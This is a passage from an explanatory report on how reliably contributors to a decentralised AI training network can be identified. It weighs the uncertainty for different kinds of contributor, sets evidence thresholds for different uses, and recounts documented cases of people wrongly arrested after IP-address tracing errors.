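
**The hobbyist** lives with two other adults. An investigator gets the subscriber's name from the internet provider and the email address from the login company. The email company then reports that someone uses the account from the same home IP address, and the internet provider names the same subscriber again. Both identifications rest on the same customer record, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The match shows that the email account and the peer share a connection, but not which of the three residents uses them.

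If all three residents are equally likely to run the peer, 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain. Suppose the email account's recovery phone number belongs to one of them, and that this is 20 times as likely if that resident runs the peer. The odds for that resident rise from 1:2 to 10:1, a probability of 91%, and 0.53 bits remain. The other 9% covers cases such as a flatmate using a shared account. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) found the same limit when trying to re-identify people from their web searches. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could confirm which account a search came from, but not who had typed it.

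**The firm** keeps its three hotkeys under one coldkey. This doesn't reveal the firm's name, but it lets anyone see that a swarm of 24 peers has at most 22 owners. A randomly chosen update is three times as likely to come from the firm as from any other owner, so the entropy is 4.39 bits, slightly less than the 4.46 bits for 22 equally likely owners.

If the host and the exchange name the same firm, the match is strong evidence, provided each company checked the customer's identity separately. If both accepted a copy of the same registration document, someone posing as the firm could have fooled both. Even if the name is correct, the firm may not be running the peers for itself. It might rent out ready-made servers and collect the rewards on a customer's behalf.

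**The volunteer** is hard to identify mainly because there is no list of candidates. Suppose an observer learns that the volunteer is one of 10,000 members of the project's public forum, whose profiles give a time zone and a GPU model. One member in ten has a time zone that fits the peer's hours, and one in 20 has a GPU that fits its speed. If these traits are independent, about 50 members remain, or 5.6 bits of uncertainty. But if one in eight members in that time zone owns that GPU, about 125 remain. The calculation also fails if the profile is out of date or the volunteer rents a machine abroad.

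If the training software leaked the volunteer's home IP address, as BitTorrent programs did over Tor, a state could narrow the candidates to the members of one household.

### Finding one contributor or mapping the network

A report that researchers have "de-anonymised contributors" may mean that they found a few careless people or identified most of the swarm. Suppose each of 24 contributors has an independent 10% chance of making a mistake that reveals their name, such as reusing a nickname. An observer then has a 92% chance (1 − 0.9^24) of naming at least one contributor, but only a 10% chance of naming a particular one, and a chance below one in ten million of naming more than half of the swarm.

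One participant's exposure isn't always independent of another's, though. A leak in the standard software could reveal nearly everyone's IP address at once, and a gatekeeper's records could reveal the names behind the peers. An assessment of how easily someone could map a network should therefore look first at shared software and central records. The risk to one contributor also depends on their habits and how much public information there is about them.

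### How much certainty each use needs

The right standard depends on what happens if the identification is wrong. If acting on a correct identification brings a benefit B and acting on a wrong one causes harm C, it is worth acting only when the probability of being right exceeds

C / (B + C).

The threshold is 50% if the harm is as large as the benefit, and 99% if the harm is 99 times as large. Nobody can measure B and C exactly, but because the threshold depends on their ratio, one standard can't serve every purpose.

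**Publishing statistics** doesn't require a correct answer for every address, as long as the error rates are known. In the earlier example of 500 listed addresses, the test caught 95% of contributors and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. From its 32.3 flags, an assessor can estimate the number of contributors as

(32.3 − 0.02 × 500) / (0.95 − 0.02) ≈ 24.

The estimate is right even though 29% of the flags are wrong. Publishing the list of flagged addresses would be a different matter.

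**Notifying a host** requires reliable evidence about a machine, but not the customer's name. The notice should rest on direct observation rather than a peer list, and give the IP address, port and exact time. If the host automatically suspends servers after a complaint, the sender needs stronger evidence than a request to investigate would require.

**Acting against a person**, for example through a search, a lawsuit or public naming, requires evidence for every step linking the address to the decision-maker. In *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, Casey (2002) proposes a scale on which data are "probable" when several independent sources agree, and "almost certain" when those sources are also protected against tampering. An IP address is "highly uncertain" if there are signs that someone used a proxy. The scale rates the data, not the conclusions drawn from them. Casey describes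 a search for a suspected hacker in California that found only a frightened home owner whose computer someone else had broken into.

IOCCO recommended that investigators copy IP addresses and times electronically instead of retyping them, compare the results for more than one address, and look for other evidence before a search. In the house-number case, the subscriber's details already conflicted with the electoral roll before the arrest. An assessor should look for such contradictions as actively as for further matches.

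### What happens to people wrongly named

Most known mistakes are simple. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*, from IOCCO's successor, IPCO, counts 1,730 reportable errors in British authorities' requests for communications data, or 0.5% of authorisations. About seven in ten involved a wrong identifier or a wrong time or date. IPCO judged none of that year's errors serious, but calls linking an IP address to a property or person "still the biggest risk of a serious error". In one case, police questioned the wrong household because the address they received had been cut short, even though the company had attached a warning. The 0.5% also covers telephone numbers and includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it isn't an error rate for tracing IP addresses.

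Earlier mistakes had worse consequences. The Independent reports that in 2017, errors led police to interview or arrest 19 innocent people in 11 cases. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* includes a case in which a member of staff selected 2019 instead of 2018 when looking up an IP address, and police arrested an innocent customer. *IP Address Resolution Errors*, a chapter of IOCCO's report, describes people who were wrongly arrested for child abuse offences, had to tell their employers, and had their children taken into care.

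Those suspicions were of something far more serious than taking part in a training run, which isn't normally an offence. But someone wrongly named as a contributor could still lose a server account, face questions about sanctions or undeclared income, or attract thieves who expect to find expensive GPUs and cryptocurrency. They may also find the claim hard to disprove, because a person who has never run a peer has no key or training log to show.
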